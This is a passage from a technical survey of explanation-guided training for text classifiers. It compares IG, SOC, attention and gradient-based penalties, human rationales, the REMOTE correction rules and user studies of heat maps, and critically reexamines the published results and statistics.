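The IG results illustrate the problem. The experiments used IG only for racial bias in BERT on Civil Comments because it takes a lot of compute. The figures below are in percentage points, and lower is better.

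| Measure | Unregularised | IG explanation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Difference in false-positive rate | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Difference in false-negative rate | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 |

These figures are for the version that penalises the absolute values of the coordinate scores. The classifier became more even-handed in the hateful comments it missed but less even-handed in the harmless comments it flagged, and flagging harmless comments was the error Liu and Avci set out to correct. The published table gives the same pair of numbers for the first two measures, so one pair may be a misprint. Liu and Avci's near-perfect result came from short template sentences. The IG penalty had a smaller and less consistent effect on real comments about black and white people.

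Computing IG scores for BERT took 7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.6 for gradient times input and 0.5 for occlusion. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, IG needed about 102 gigabytes and two graphics processors just to compute the scores, without training on them. Occlusion took longer than IG when Wang and colleagues scored every token. To avoid this in training, they masked all the listed words at once, which needs only one extra pass.

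Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training texts in which words for one group replace words for another. On racial bias in BERT, it reduced individual unfairness to 0.55, compared with 1.47 or 2.76 for gradient times input, depending on how the penalty combined the coordinates. However, augmentation also lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 76.8% and increased the difference in false-negative rates from 10 to 18 points.

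Combining augmentation with the better version of gradient times input reduced individual unfairness to 0.001. Wang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. It is too early to recommend the combination, because their table for the combinations gives no accuracy figures, and a classifier that gave every text the same probability would have an unfairness score of zero.

Their evidence on incomplete lists is more encouraging than Attanasio and colleagues'. They penalised only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", and measured bias with 222 words for each gender. The penalty worked almost as well as with the full list. Pronouns are very common and closely related to the other gendered words, so a short list may be enough for gender but fail for groups whose names have less in common.

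Training against a score can also make that score less useful for finding the remaining bias. Wang and colleagues tested how well each method's scores for the listed words predicted individual unfairness in models already trained to reduce racial bias. Attention scores became much worse predictors, especially in models trained with attention penalties. IG scores also became less informative after training with gradient-based penalties. Occlusion and the length of the gradient vector remained reliable, whichever method had guided the training. None of the attribution methods was consistently as good at identifying the fairest of several finished models as swapping the groups' names in validation texts and measuring the change in output. Swapping names also usually takes less computation.

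## Training experiments with human-marked evidence

A word list gives a word the same target wherever it appears. A list of positive words would raise the score of "funny" in "a very funny film" and also in "the projector made a funny noise", where the word has no bearing on the film's quality. Human rationales avoid this problem because people mark the tokens that support the label in each text. They also give every token a target, high if a person marked it and low otherwise. The experiments below test whether training towards these targets makes classifiers more accurate on new kinds of text, and whether the classifiers then rely on the marked tokens.

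### Measuring the distance between scores and marks

A person's marks turn a text into a row of ones and zeros. Attention weights sum to 1, so for attention the usual practice is to divide the marks by the number of marked tokens. If someone marks "truly" and "dull" in "a truly dull film", the targets are 0, ½, ½ and 0. To compare the scores aᵢ with the targets tᵢ, developers can choose between several distances:

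- Mean absolute error: (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − tᵢ|
- Mean squared error: (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²
- KL divergence: (1/n) Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ / aᵢ), where unmarked tokens add nothing
- Order loss: Σ [min(aᵢ/u − 1, 0)]², summed over the marked tokens, where u is the highest score of any unmarked token

The table applies them to two possible sets of scores for "a truly dull film".

| Distance | Scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | Scores 0.1, 0.79, 0.01, 0.1 |
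|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| Squared error | 0.010 | 0.086 |
| KL divergence | 0.056 | 0.43 |
| Order loss | 0 | 0.81 |

In the second set, "dull" gets almost no credit. The absolute error is about 2.5 times as large as in the first set, but the KL divergence is almost 8 times as large, because it grows without limit as a marked token's score approaches zero. The order loss is zero once every marked token outscores every unmarked one. It is therefore more tolerant of marks that are wrong or of unequal importance, but it provides no gradient once the order is right.

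### Accuracy on unseen datasets

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six distances and three guided methods. They used BigBird, a 2020 Transformer that accepts long texts. For sentiment, they trained it on film-review sentences from SST and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, which contains full-length film reviews. They also trained it on e-SNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on MNLI, which has the same task but takes its text from different sources.

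The three guided methods were top-layer attention, gradient times input, and UNIREX, in which a model learns to produce the scores. The table shows the results with absolute error, averaged over three training runs. The figures are accuracy for sentiment and F1 for the other task, in per cent.

| Guided method | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
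| Gradient times input | 94.1 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| UNIREX | 94.7 | 90.2 ± 1.2 | 92.1 ± 1.6 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 44.2 ± 0.9 |

Guidance hardly changed accuracy on SST. Models guided using attention or gradient times input beat the unregularised model on every unseen dataset, by more than 5 points on Movies. Absolute error was the best distance measure for sentiment, but no measure was consistently best for the other task.

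Joshi and colleagues report many of the gains as statistically significant, including those for gradient times input with absolute error, but it is unclear how they reached this result for sentiment. Their test, a one-sided Welch's t-test, gives p-values of 0.12 to 0.15 for that model on the three unseen sentiment datasets when applied to the published means and standard deviations. They also compared 18 combinations of method and distance on four unseen datasets, so three or four of the 72 comparisons should come out significant by chance. The gain on MNLI is better supported, with a p-value of about 0.03 for gradient times input with squared error, although the score of 54.2 ± 2.7 is still low for a task with three classes.

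They also used contrast sets, in which people edit test texts slightly so that the correct label changes. Consistency is the share of texts for which the classifier labels both the original and all its edited versions correctly. On IMDB reviews, consistency rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradient times input and 81.3% with attention. This suggests that the guided classifiers respond better to the words that matter, although accuracy on the unedited reviews also rose, from 88.4% to about 91%. On a contrast set for the other task, consistency with gradient times input stayed between 16% and 18% for most distances, close to the unregularised model's 16.8%.

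### The source and number of marks

Marking every training text takes a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues also derived targets from two published lists of sentiment words, AFINN and SenticNet. With gradient times input and absolute error, targets from the lists gave accuracies of 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on Movies, while marks in each text gave 94.6% and 95.5%. Consistency on IMDB was higher with the lists, at 83.5%.

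Models trained with marks in each text did better than those trained with lists when tested on synthetic sentences for particular abilities, such as handling negation and typing errors. Three of the six guided models trained with marks failed less often than the unregularised model, but only one of the six trained with lists did.

Sentiment may be an easy case for lists, because the words that support a sentiment label are similar across texts. The "human" marks on SST were also derived heuristically from the dataset's existing annotations, not made by people highlighting each sentence. The comparison doesn't show that a list would work as well for a task such as e-SNLI, where the evidence depends on how two sentences relate.

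The results for smaller numbers of marked texts are erratic. The table gives accuracy on Movies when only part of the training set has marks. In the last row, the marked texts are those in which the unregularised model's highest attribution scores are lowest.

| Choice of texts | 0% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.8 | 92.4 | 86.2 | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| Lowest attribution scores | 89.8 | 96.5 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 95.5 |

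There is no obvious reason why marking 15% of the texts should give worse results than marking none. Differences of this size probably come largely from variation between training runs, so it would be unwise to conclude that 5% is enough.

Joshi and colleagues also estimated the value of an annotator's time. Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to mark the evidence for a label they were given, and 263 seconds to do both. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, 30 minutes of marking improved the classifier about as much as 24 hours of labelling. At those speeds, workers would mark about 16 sentences in 30 minutes and label about 615 in 24 hours. Such a large advantage needs confirmation. The contrast-set results for 24 and 48 hours of marking are identical, and 48 hours is enough time to mark more than the 1,000 sentences available.

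### Whether guidance changes the evidence the classifier uses

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether better accuracy on unseen datasets comes from relying more on the marked tokens. In a study that they revised in February 2025, they trained a RoBERTa version of BigBird on 6,920 SST sentences, with absolute error as the distance and 15 training runs for each setting. They guided top-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input. They then checked the finished classifiers with these three methods and two more that are too slow for training:

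- ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to the output of each attention block and combines these contributions across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.
- DecompX follows each token's contribution through the whole network, including the feed-forward layers. One version stops at the final vector, and the other continues through the prediction layer, or classification head, to the logit.

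If the classifier relies on the marked tokens, attribution methods not used in training should also give those tokens higher scores. AUC measures this as the probability that a random marked token gets a higher score than a random unmarked one, with 50% expected by chance. "Joint" training adds the explanation loss with a fixed strength of 1, and "constrained" training forces that loss below a limit.

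| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
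| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Joint training with attention raised the attention score from well below chance to 78.6, but the DecompX score stayed at about 58. Forcing the loss lower raised the attention score to 87.6, but the DecompX score still didn't change. The other methods give little sign that the classifier learned to use the human evidence, although someone who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that it had.

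### How a classifier can satisfy the loss in its top layer

By the top layer, each position in the text already holds information from other words. Suppose a review contains the word "dull", which a person marked, and an actor's name, which the classifier uses as a shortcut. Training can bring the explanation loss to zero as follows:

1. In a lower layer, the position of "dull" takes 80% of its new vector from the name and 20% from its own old vector.
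2. In the top layer, the marker token for the whole text puts all its attention on the position of "dull".
3. Top-layer attention therefore gives "dull" a score of 1 and the name a score of 0, which matches the marks exactly.
4. The prediction layer still receives mostly information about the name, so changing the name still changes the output.

A loss on attention rollout would detect this. If we leave out the identity matrix for simplicity, rollout multiplies the weights of the two layers and gives "dull" a score of 0.2 and the name 0.8. To lower the loss, the optimiser has to change the lower layer too. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. The gradient of a rollout score contains a term for the attention in the layer below, which in turn contains a term for the next layer down, while the gradient of a top-layer attention score has no such terms.

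Their measurements fit this account. When they computed the AUC separately for each layer, guiding attention improved it only at the top. They call this "hacking" the loss, but it only requires an optimiser that finds an easy way to reduce the loss.

Guiding attention may still have changed the classifier's use of the marked tokens a little, since the ALTI score rose from 59.0 to 64.5 in joint training and 68.3 in constrained training. All these measurements are also attribution scores, which can be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues found that ALTI and DecompX performed best on deletion tests of the unregularised model, but they did not test the guided models by changing the texts. Planting a shortcut in the training texts, while marking other tokens as the evidence, would show more directly whether guidance stops the classifier from using the shortcut.

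### Forcing the explanation loss down

Joint training with rollout or gradient times input barely changed even the guided scores. To find out how low the loss could go, Ferreira and colleagues trained some classifiers on the explanation loss alone. The loss for rollout fell to 0.032, compared with 0.064 in joint training. They then replaced the fixed strength with a constraint:

minimise L_class, subject to L_expl ≤ b,

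where the limit b is close to the lowest value they had found. The standard way to solve such a problem is to minimise L_class + μ(L_expl − b) and to increase μ for as long as L_expl exceeds b. The optimiser can therefore no longer ignore the explanation loss in order to classify better.

When rollout was the guided method, the constraint changed every score. DecompX rose from 58.5 to 76.9 with the classification head, and from 57.5 to 81.3 without it. DecompX with the head rose less, from 59.5 to 65.5, on 50 Yelp reviews annotated with the help of a language model and corrected by hand.

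The constraint also made the classifiers less accurate. The table shows F1 in per cent, with the standard deviation over the 15 runs for the unseen datasets.

| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 94.4 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
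| Joint, gradient times input | 94.1 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 91.6 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

The fall on Movies from 91.0 to 75.8 is the most striking result, but it is not the best evidence that relying on marked tokens harms a classifier, because constrained training with gradient times input was unstable. Only about one run in three kept both losses low, so the researchers trained extra models, and even the 15 runs they report vary by 15 points. The score for DecompX with the head rose only from 58.5 to 61.3, so it is doubtful that these classifiers relied much more on the marked tokens.

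The results for rollout are more informative, because training was stable and the other methods also show that the classifier changed. F1 fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the unseen datasets and by 3.3 points on SST. The constraint therefore made the classifier somewhat worse in general, not particularly worse on unfamiliar reviews.

### Explanations for the gains on unseen data

Joshi and colleagues expected guidance to help on new data because words that people regard as evidence should remain useful when the source of the text changes. The results of Ferreira and colleagues count against this explanation. Guiding rollout in joint training raised the average F1 on all four unseen datasets, although it barely affected any of the attribution scores. In the setting where the classifiers clearly relied more on the marked tokens, they did worse. Runs with higher AUC, on either SST or the unseen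 reviews, also did not tend to have higher F1 on unseen data.

The standard deviations across runs suggest that guidance makes bad training runs less common. Joint training with attention reduced them from 4.4 to 2.4 points on Movies and from 1.0 to 0.4 on Yelp. This could also explain why the gains in *ER-TEST* were so large. With only three runs, one bad run of the unregularised model lowers its average a lot, and its standard deviation on Movies was 6.8 points. With 15 runs of a closely related model, guiding attention improved results on Movies by 2.1 points, compared with 6.3 in *ER-TEST*. The gain on Yelp was only 0.7 points but statistically clearer, at about 2.4 standard errors.

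The guided models may have had fewer bad runs for reasons unrelated to the human marks. Ferreira and colleagues tuned the settings for each method separately, and the models with guided attention used a lower learning rate than the unregularised ones. They also used the total validation loss to decide when to stop training. This loss includes the explanation loss only in the guided models, so the two kinds of model may have stopped at different stages. Repeating the experiment with the same settings and randomly marked tokens would show how much of the gain depends on where people placed the marks.

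But the constrained experiments don't rule out a benefit from a moderate increase in reliance on marked tokens, because the limit b was extreme, close to the lowest achievable loss. When the researchers increased the fixed strength in steps up to 100, the explanation loss fell and the classification loss on SST rose, but they did not report accuracy on unseen datasets at these strengths. All their results also come from one model and one task. On MNLI, where *ER-TEST* had its best-supported gain, guidance may still have helped by changing the evidence the classifier used.

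### Implications for IG and SOC

Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Ferreira and colleagues guided training with IG or SOC, so their results apply to these methods only by analogy. IG most resembles gradient times input, because its slopes also depend on every layer of the network. Rearranging the top layer's attention without changing the classifier's function would not change the IG scores. However, DecompX scores moved only slightly when training constrained gradient times input, which shows that covering every layer does not guarantee a change in the evidence. IG scores can also reach their targets because slopes cancel each other out.

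SOC and plain occlusion depend only on the classifier's outputs. In the example with "dull" and the actor's name, masking the name would still change the output, so the name's occlusion score would remain high and the loss would not be zero. However, the optimiser can reduce such a loss in another way, by changing how the classifier responds to texts that contain padding, which people never write, while barely changing how it treats complete texts.

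Marks for every token also increase the computation SOC needs relative to IG. SOC has to score every token instead of only the listed words, and a 25-token sentence takes 250 runs of the classifier even with five samples per token. IG scores all the tokens together, so the number of steps does not grow with the length of the text.

When a text has several marked tokens, completeness often prevents them from all reaching an IG target of 1, as with Liu and Avci's toxic words. A developer could instead set each token's target to a share of the actual change in output.

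To compare IG and SOC directly, researchers could train one classifier with each method on the same marked texts, with a shortcut planted among the unmarked tokens. Editing the shortcut in test texts would show whether either classifier still used it, without relying on any attribution method.

### The trade-off between accuracy and plausibility

How much accuracy a developer gives up for plausible explanations depends on how they measure plausibility. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues on SST, constraining attention raised the AUC of the attention scores by 52 points with no loss of F1, but it did not raise the AUC of the DecompX scores with the head. Constraining rollout raised the AUC of those DecompX scores by 18 points and lowered F1 by 3.3 points. A trade-off curve drawn with scores from the method constrained in training can therefore be far too optimistic.

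In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) leave attribution scores out of the loss for this reason. They show the classifier the marked tokens by themselves and compare its logit with the logits for random sets of tokens from the same text:

L_contrast = −log [ exp(g(r)) / Σⱼ exp(g(rⱼ)) ].

Here g is the logit of the correct class, r contains only the marked tokens, and the sum runs over r and the random sets. If the logit is 2 for the marked tokens and 0 for each of two random sets, the loss is 0.24. If all three logits are equal, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. The loss is therefore lower when the marked tokens give the classifier more evidence for the label than the random sets do.

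The full objective is w₁ · L_class + w₂ · L_contrast, with w₁ + w₂ = 1. A solver trains a series of classifiers with different weights and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones. It drops a classifier if another is at least as good on both accuracy and plausibility and better on at least one. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 94%, 92% and 91% and plausibility scores of 60, 80 and 75. The solver drops the third because it is worse than the second on both measures, and the developer has to choose between the other two.

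Resck and colleagues tested this on hate speech, tweets and film reviews, using two small versions of BERT and a logistic regression. They report significantly more plausible explanations, with a small and sometimes negligible loss of accuracy. The approach works with any attribution method, including slow ones such as LIME, because training never has to compute the scores.

The optimiser can't reduce this loss just by rearranging attention weights, since the loss depends only on the classifier's outputs. But those outputs are for fragments of text, which LIME and the deletion tests also use. The contrastive loss directly raises the correct class's logit when the input contains only the marked tokens, which can improve sufficiency even if the classifier processes complete texts as before. It would be useful to test these classifiers on complete texts with the marked words or the likely shortcuts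 replaced.

### When explanations can help at all

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three ways to use human explanations. A developer can train the model to produce them as targets, give them to the model as extra inputs, or use them as a prior, which makes some settings of the model's weights more probable than others before it sees the labels. Explanation regularisation uses them as a prior. Training normally looks for the weights θ that maximise

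p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ),

where X is the texts, Y the labels and p(θ) the prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns the first factor into the classification loss. If the prior is proportional to exp(−λ · L_expl(θ)), the second factor becomes λ · L_expl plus a constant, and the sum is the objective used throughout these experiments.

Hase and Bansal point out that using explanations as a prior requires an interpretation, which is a rule for what an explanation implies about the model's weights. In explanation regularisation, the attribution method provides this rule. Correct human marks can still fail to help if the rule is wrong, for example if it equates high top-layer attention on a word with the model using that word.

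An explanation also has to give the model information that it couldn't get from the labelled examples. To study this, Hase and Bansal designed an artificial task in which each input is a sequence of 20 integers. The first integer identifies a hidden rule, and the second selects one of the rule's two pairs of numbers. If the sequence begins with 962 and 1, for example, the rule might be that the label is 1 when 80 appears more often than 40. An explanation states the two pairs that belong to 962. The training set has 5,000 sequences and 500 rules, so the model sees only ten examples of each rule.

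RoBERTa classified fewer than 65% of new sequences correctly without explanations. When a second model retrieved relevant explanations from the training set and added them to the input, accuracy rose above 95%. With more examples per rule, however, a model can learn the rules from the labels and needs explanations less. A model can even infer a rule when the identifying number is missing, presumably because the numbers that matter appear unusually often.

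The same method brought no improvement on three real datasets, including e-SNLI. This fits the lack of improvement on SST, where training on labels alone already gave 94% accuracy. It is also consistent with the gains on MNLI in *ER-TEST*, because Hase and Bansal gave the model written explanations as inputs, while Joshi and colleagues used marked tokens as a prior and found their clearest gain on a dataset they hadn't trained on.

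Marked evidence should be most useful when a shortcut and the real evidence predict the training labels equally well, because training on the labels alone then does not favor the real evidence. Hase and Bansal tested a version of this by making the wrong pair of numbers agree with the right pair in training. Models learned to rely on the right pair over the wrong one only in a narrow set of situations, even when explanations identified the right pair.

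## Studies in which people read and correct the scores

In the experiments with word lists and human rationales, people chose the targets without looking at the classifier's scores. In another approach, people see the scores first. A program makes a heat map by colouring each word of a text by its attribution score, a person points out a score that looks wrong, and the program uses the correction to retrain the classifier. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews many versions of this loop. The approach can save work, because people only have to correct the classifier where it goes wrong. But a correction is only useful if the person has read the colours correctly and the fault lies in the classifier, not in the scores.

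### Corrections by click

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, built a web interface for correcting a classifier's word scores. It displays a training text that the classifier labels correctly and highlights words based on their scores from a gradient-based method such as IG. If the classifier relies on "muslims" to call a post hateful, the user can click the word and choose "remove", which sets its target score to 0. Choosing "add" sets the target to 1. A second view ranks words by their average score, and removing a word there sets its target to 0 in every text that contains it. The program then retrains the classifier with an explanation loss.

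In a study by Lee and colleagues, two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text to correct the highlights, compared with 110 seconds to mark the evidence from scratch. But to measure accuracy, the researchers simulated the corrections with existing human rationales and a list of group names. The simulation left out mistakes a person might make while reading the highlights, such as misreading a colour or overlooking a word.

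With these corrections, a classifier trained on SST improved from 82.0% to 94.0% on full-length film reviews. The 82.0% may come from an unlucky training run, because a similar unregularised model in *ER-TEST* averaged 89.8%. For hate speech, removing the group names changed accuracy on Gab from 64.5% to between 59.3% and 67.9%, depending on the loss and which texts it covered.

### REMOTE: corrections written as rules

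Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, collected corrections from real people. Their method, REMOTE, adapts a classifier trained on one source of text to another source. It assumes that the developer has the classifier and plenty of unlabelled texts from the new source, but not the original training data. For each text, an annotator

1. reads the text and labels it,
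2. looks at the classifier's prediction and a SOC heat map, and
3. writes a correction if the heat map conflicts with their own reading.

The three steps took an average of 12, 5 and 25 seconds for hate speech, and 4, 2 and 14 seconds for reviews.

People can click to mark a score as wrong in one text or in all texts, but a written correction also lets them specify when it is wrong. They can name particular words, describe them (as a negative word or a person's name, for instance) and state how they relate, such as that one modifies the other. They then say whether to raise or lower the attribution score of a word or the interaction between two words.

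For example, a classifier called the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive and gave "distressing" a low score. The annotator labelled the sentence negative and wrote this correction:

- X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive".
- X is negative and Z is positive.
- X is immediately before Y, and Y is immediately before Z.
- The attribution score of X should be increased.

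A parser turns the correction into a rule, B → H, where B describes the words and H is the advice. It translates 301 common expressions, such as "directly after", into 83 logical predicates. At first it parsed about 85% of the corrections properly, and the researchers extended its vocabulary until it handled them all. It parsed 92.2% of 116 new corrections correctly without further changes. The program discards any rule that doesn't match the sentence it came from.

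Strict matching applies the example rule only to sentences that contain "distressing" and "attractive". Soft matching compares the words' BERT vectors, so the rule also matches "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", with "depressing" in place of "distressing" and "entertaining" in place of "attractive". The program labels this sentence negative and sets a higher target for "depressing", although no annotator has read the sentence.

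Soft matching also tolerates small differences in distance. If a rule allows a distance of at most r words and the actual distance d is greater, the condition scores

z = max(1 − ¼ · [(d − r)/(r + 1)]², 0).

If the limit is 3 and the actual distance is 5, z is about 0.94. Two conditions joined by "and" score max(z₁ + z₂ − 1, 0), so adding a second condition that scores 0.8 lowers the total to 0.74. The researchers accepted matches above a threshold of 0.55 to 0.7, depending on the dataset.

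The training objective is

L = L′ + α(L_attr + L_inter).

L′ is the classification loss on the labels that the rules assign. L_attr is the same squared explanation loss as in the word-list experiments, with a target of 1 for a score that the annotator wants raised and 0 for one they want lowered. L_inter does the same for interaction scores, defined as

φ(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(p with q masked).

In the toy classifier, the occlusion score of "good" is −1 in "not good" and +1 once "not" is masked, which gives the correct interaction score of −2. The IG scores in the same two cases are 0 and 1, so the interaction score is −1, half the correct value. SOC averages over sentences without "not", so its score for "good" changes only from 0.8 to 1 if "not" stays masked, and the interaction score is −0.2. Starting the SOC calculation from "not" instead of "good" gives −1. The same target can therefore require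 different changes depending on the attribution method and, with SOC, on which word comes first in the formula.

### How much the corrections improved the classifiers

Yao and colleagues tested REMOTE on three pairs of datasets. They adapted two hate speech classifiers to Gab, one trained on Stormfront and the other on HatEval (the dataset of a 2019 research competition). They also adapted a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon music reviews to film reviews from SST-2. Three computer science graduate students wrote the corrections.

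| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation time | 80 min | 94 min | 15 min |
| Texts read | 212 | 285 | 47 |
| Corrections written | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| Strict matches (correctly labelled) | 329 (75%) | 237 (72%) | 1,308 (94%) |
| Soft matches (correctly labelled) | 370 (69%) | 278 (66%) | 1,737 (92%) |

The average times for the three steps add up to nearly all of these totals, so the totals probably leave out the time annotators spent checking one another's corrections and the time researchers spent extending the parser's vocabulary.

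The main version of REMOTE takes its labels from the strict matches, which are more precise, and its advice about scores from the soft matches. The next table shows results for BERT-Base, with F1 in per cent over three runs. The false-positive gap, Liu and Avci's measure of bias, is apparently in percentage points here, and lower is better.

| Training | HatEval to Gab, F1 | Gap | Stormfront to Gab, F1 | Gap | Amazon to SST-2, F1 |
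|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 29.5 ± 2.5 | 115.6 | 42.1 ± 1.5 | 16.0 | 83.5 ± 2.5 |
| Labelling random texts for the same time | 41.0 ± 0.1 | 302.6 | 45.6 ± 0.1 | 20.3 | 86.7 ± 1.0 |
| Advice only, SOC | 39.9 ± 4.4 | 56.2 | 45.7 ± 1.4 | 12.6 | 85.3 ± 0.1 |
| Rule labels only | 45.1 ± 2.2 | 80.2 | 49.0 ± 0.5 | 59.2 | 86.0 ± 0.6 |
| Rule labels and advice, IG | 47.2 ± 1.3 | 129.5 | 49.5 ± 1.1 | 12.8 | 87.0 ± 0.7 |
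| Rule labels and advice, SOC | 46.6 ± 1.1 | 49.0 | 51.1 ± 1.6 | 34.6 | 87.3 ± 0.1 |
| Labels for all target training texts | 51.5 ± 0.9 | 333.3 | 52.9 ± 1.0 | 115.0 | 92.9 ± 0.4 |

In the first pair, 80 minutes of annotation closed about four-fifths of the gap in F1 between the original classifier and one trained on labels for all 22,132 Gab training posts. But most of this gain came from the labels the rules assigned. Adding the advice about SOC scores raised F1 by only 1.3 to 2.1 points.

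REMOTE also did better than labelling random texts for the same amount of time, but the comparison on Gab favours it. Only about one Gab post in eleven is hateful, so the 394 random posts in the first comparison would contain about 36 hateful ones. The rules labelled 329 posts as hateful, about three-quarters of them correctly. The researchers then added 1,400 random posts and assumed they were harmless. Much of REMOTE's advantage may therefore come from finding rare hateful posts, which doesn't require changing attribution scores.

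IG and SOC gave similar F1 scores. IG was slightly ahead on the first pair and SOC on the other two, but the differences were at most 1.6 points over three runs and could be due to chance. Each method did better on the false-positive gap for one pair and made the original classifier's gap worse for the other.

The corrections reduced bias more consistently when the researchers used only the advice. The advice alone lowered the false-positive gap in all eight combinations of the four networks and two hate speech pairs. With the labels added, the gap fell in five cases and rose in three. With BERT-Large it fell from 124.3 to 15.3 on the first pair, but with RoBERTa it rose from 61.6 to 97.8. The labels may have caused the increases, since training on all of Gab's own labels widened the gap in seven of the eight cases.

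Yao and colleagues also trained BERT-Base with parts of the advice removed. Attribution targets alone raised F1 from 29.5 to 36.8 on the first pair and from 42.1 to 44.6 on the second. Interaction targets alone raised it to only 31.8 and 43.2, and widened the false-positive gap on the first pair to 170.7. Using both gave the highest F1 (39.9 and 45.7), but the gain over attribution targets alone was smaller than the variation between runs, and the false-positive gap was larger. These results only weakly support REMOTE's more elaborate targets.

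For the advice, soft matching outperformed strict matching by less than 2 points of F1. Corrections for harmless posts were less useful than corrections for hateful ones, and adding them lowered F1 from 39.9 to 35.7 on the first pair and from 45.7 to 43.2 on the second.

The strength of the explanation loss made little difference within the range tested. On the second pair, F1 was 50.0 at a strength of zero, peaked at 51.1 and fell to about 49.5 at the highest strengths. The extra loss increased the time per iteration from 30 to 50 seconds.

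### Whether heat maps help people predict or change the output

REMOTE's annotators could improve a classifier without understanding it well, because they also supplied labels and facts about language. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) directly tested how well people understood classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. BERT is 89.8% accurate at this task and people are only about 60% accurate, so participants could not work out the prediction just by judging the review themselves.

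Each of the 173 participants first guessed the classifier's prediction for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence, without changing what the review reported about the stay. They saw the new confidence after each edit. In the training rounds, the interface highlighted words according to an attribution method. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews.

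One group saw word weights from a linear "student" model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other reviews. Another group also saw the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. The table shows the results for BERT. The last two columns give the average reduction in confidence, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Reduction with highlights | Reduction without highlights |
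|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| IG | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Student's word weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Word weights and top words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the prediction. IG highlights helped people edit the reviews, but once the highlights were removed, they did about as well as the group that had never seen any. The group shown the student's top words changed BERT's prediction in 31.6% of the test reviews even after the words were removed, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations.

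People can apply a list of word weights to the next review because it describes a tendency, whereas a heat map explains one prediction. SOC also averages over contexts, so people might learn more from its scores than from IG's, but Arora and colleagues did not test SOC.

People also followed heat maps that didn't help them. In the LIME group, 67% of the words that participants replaced first were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with 51% in the IG group. Yet edits to the words that LIME highlighted reduced the classifier's confidence less.

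Later work suggests that the value of a heat map depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies to estimate how much explanations could add to people's judgement. LIME heat maps had moderate potential to help people detect deceptive text, but most explanations had almost none for sentiment classification, which people already do well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) says the evidence is still mixed on whether explanations help users, and that researchers rely mostly on computational tests because user studies are less common.

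### How readers misjudge coloured words

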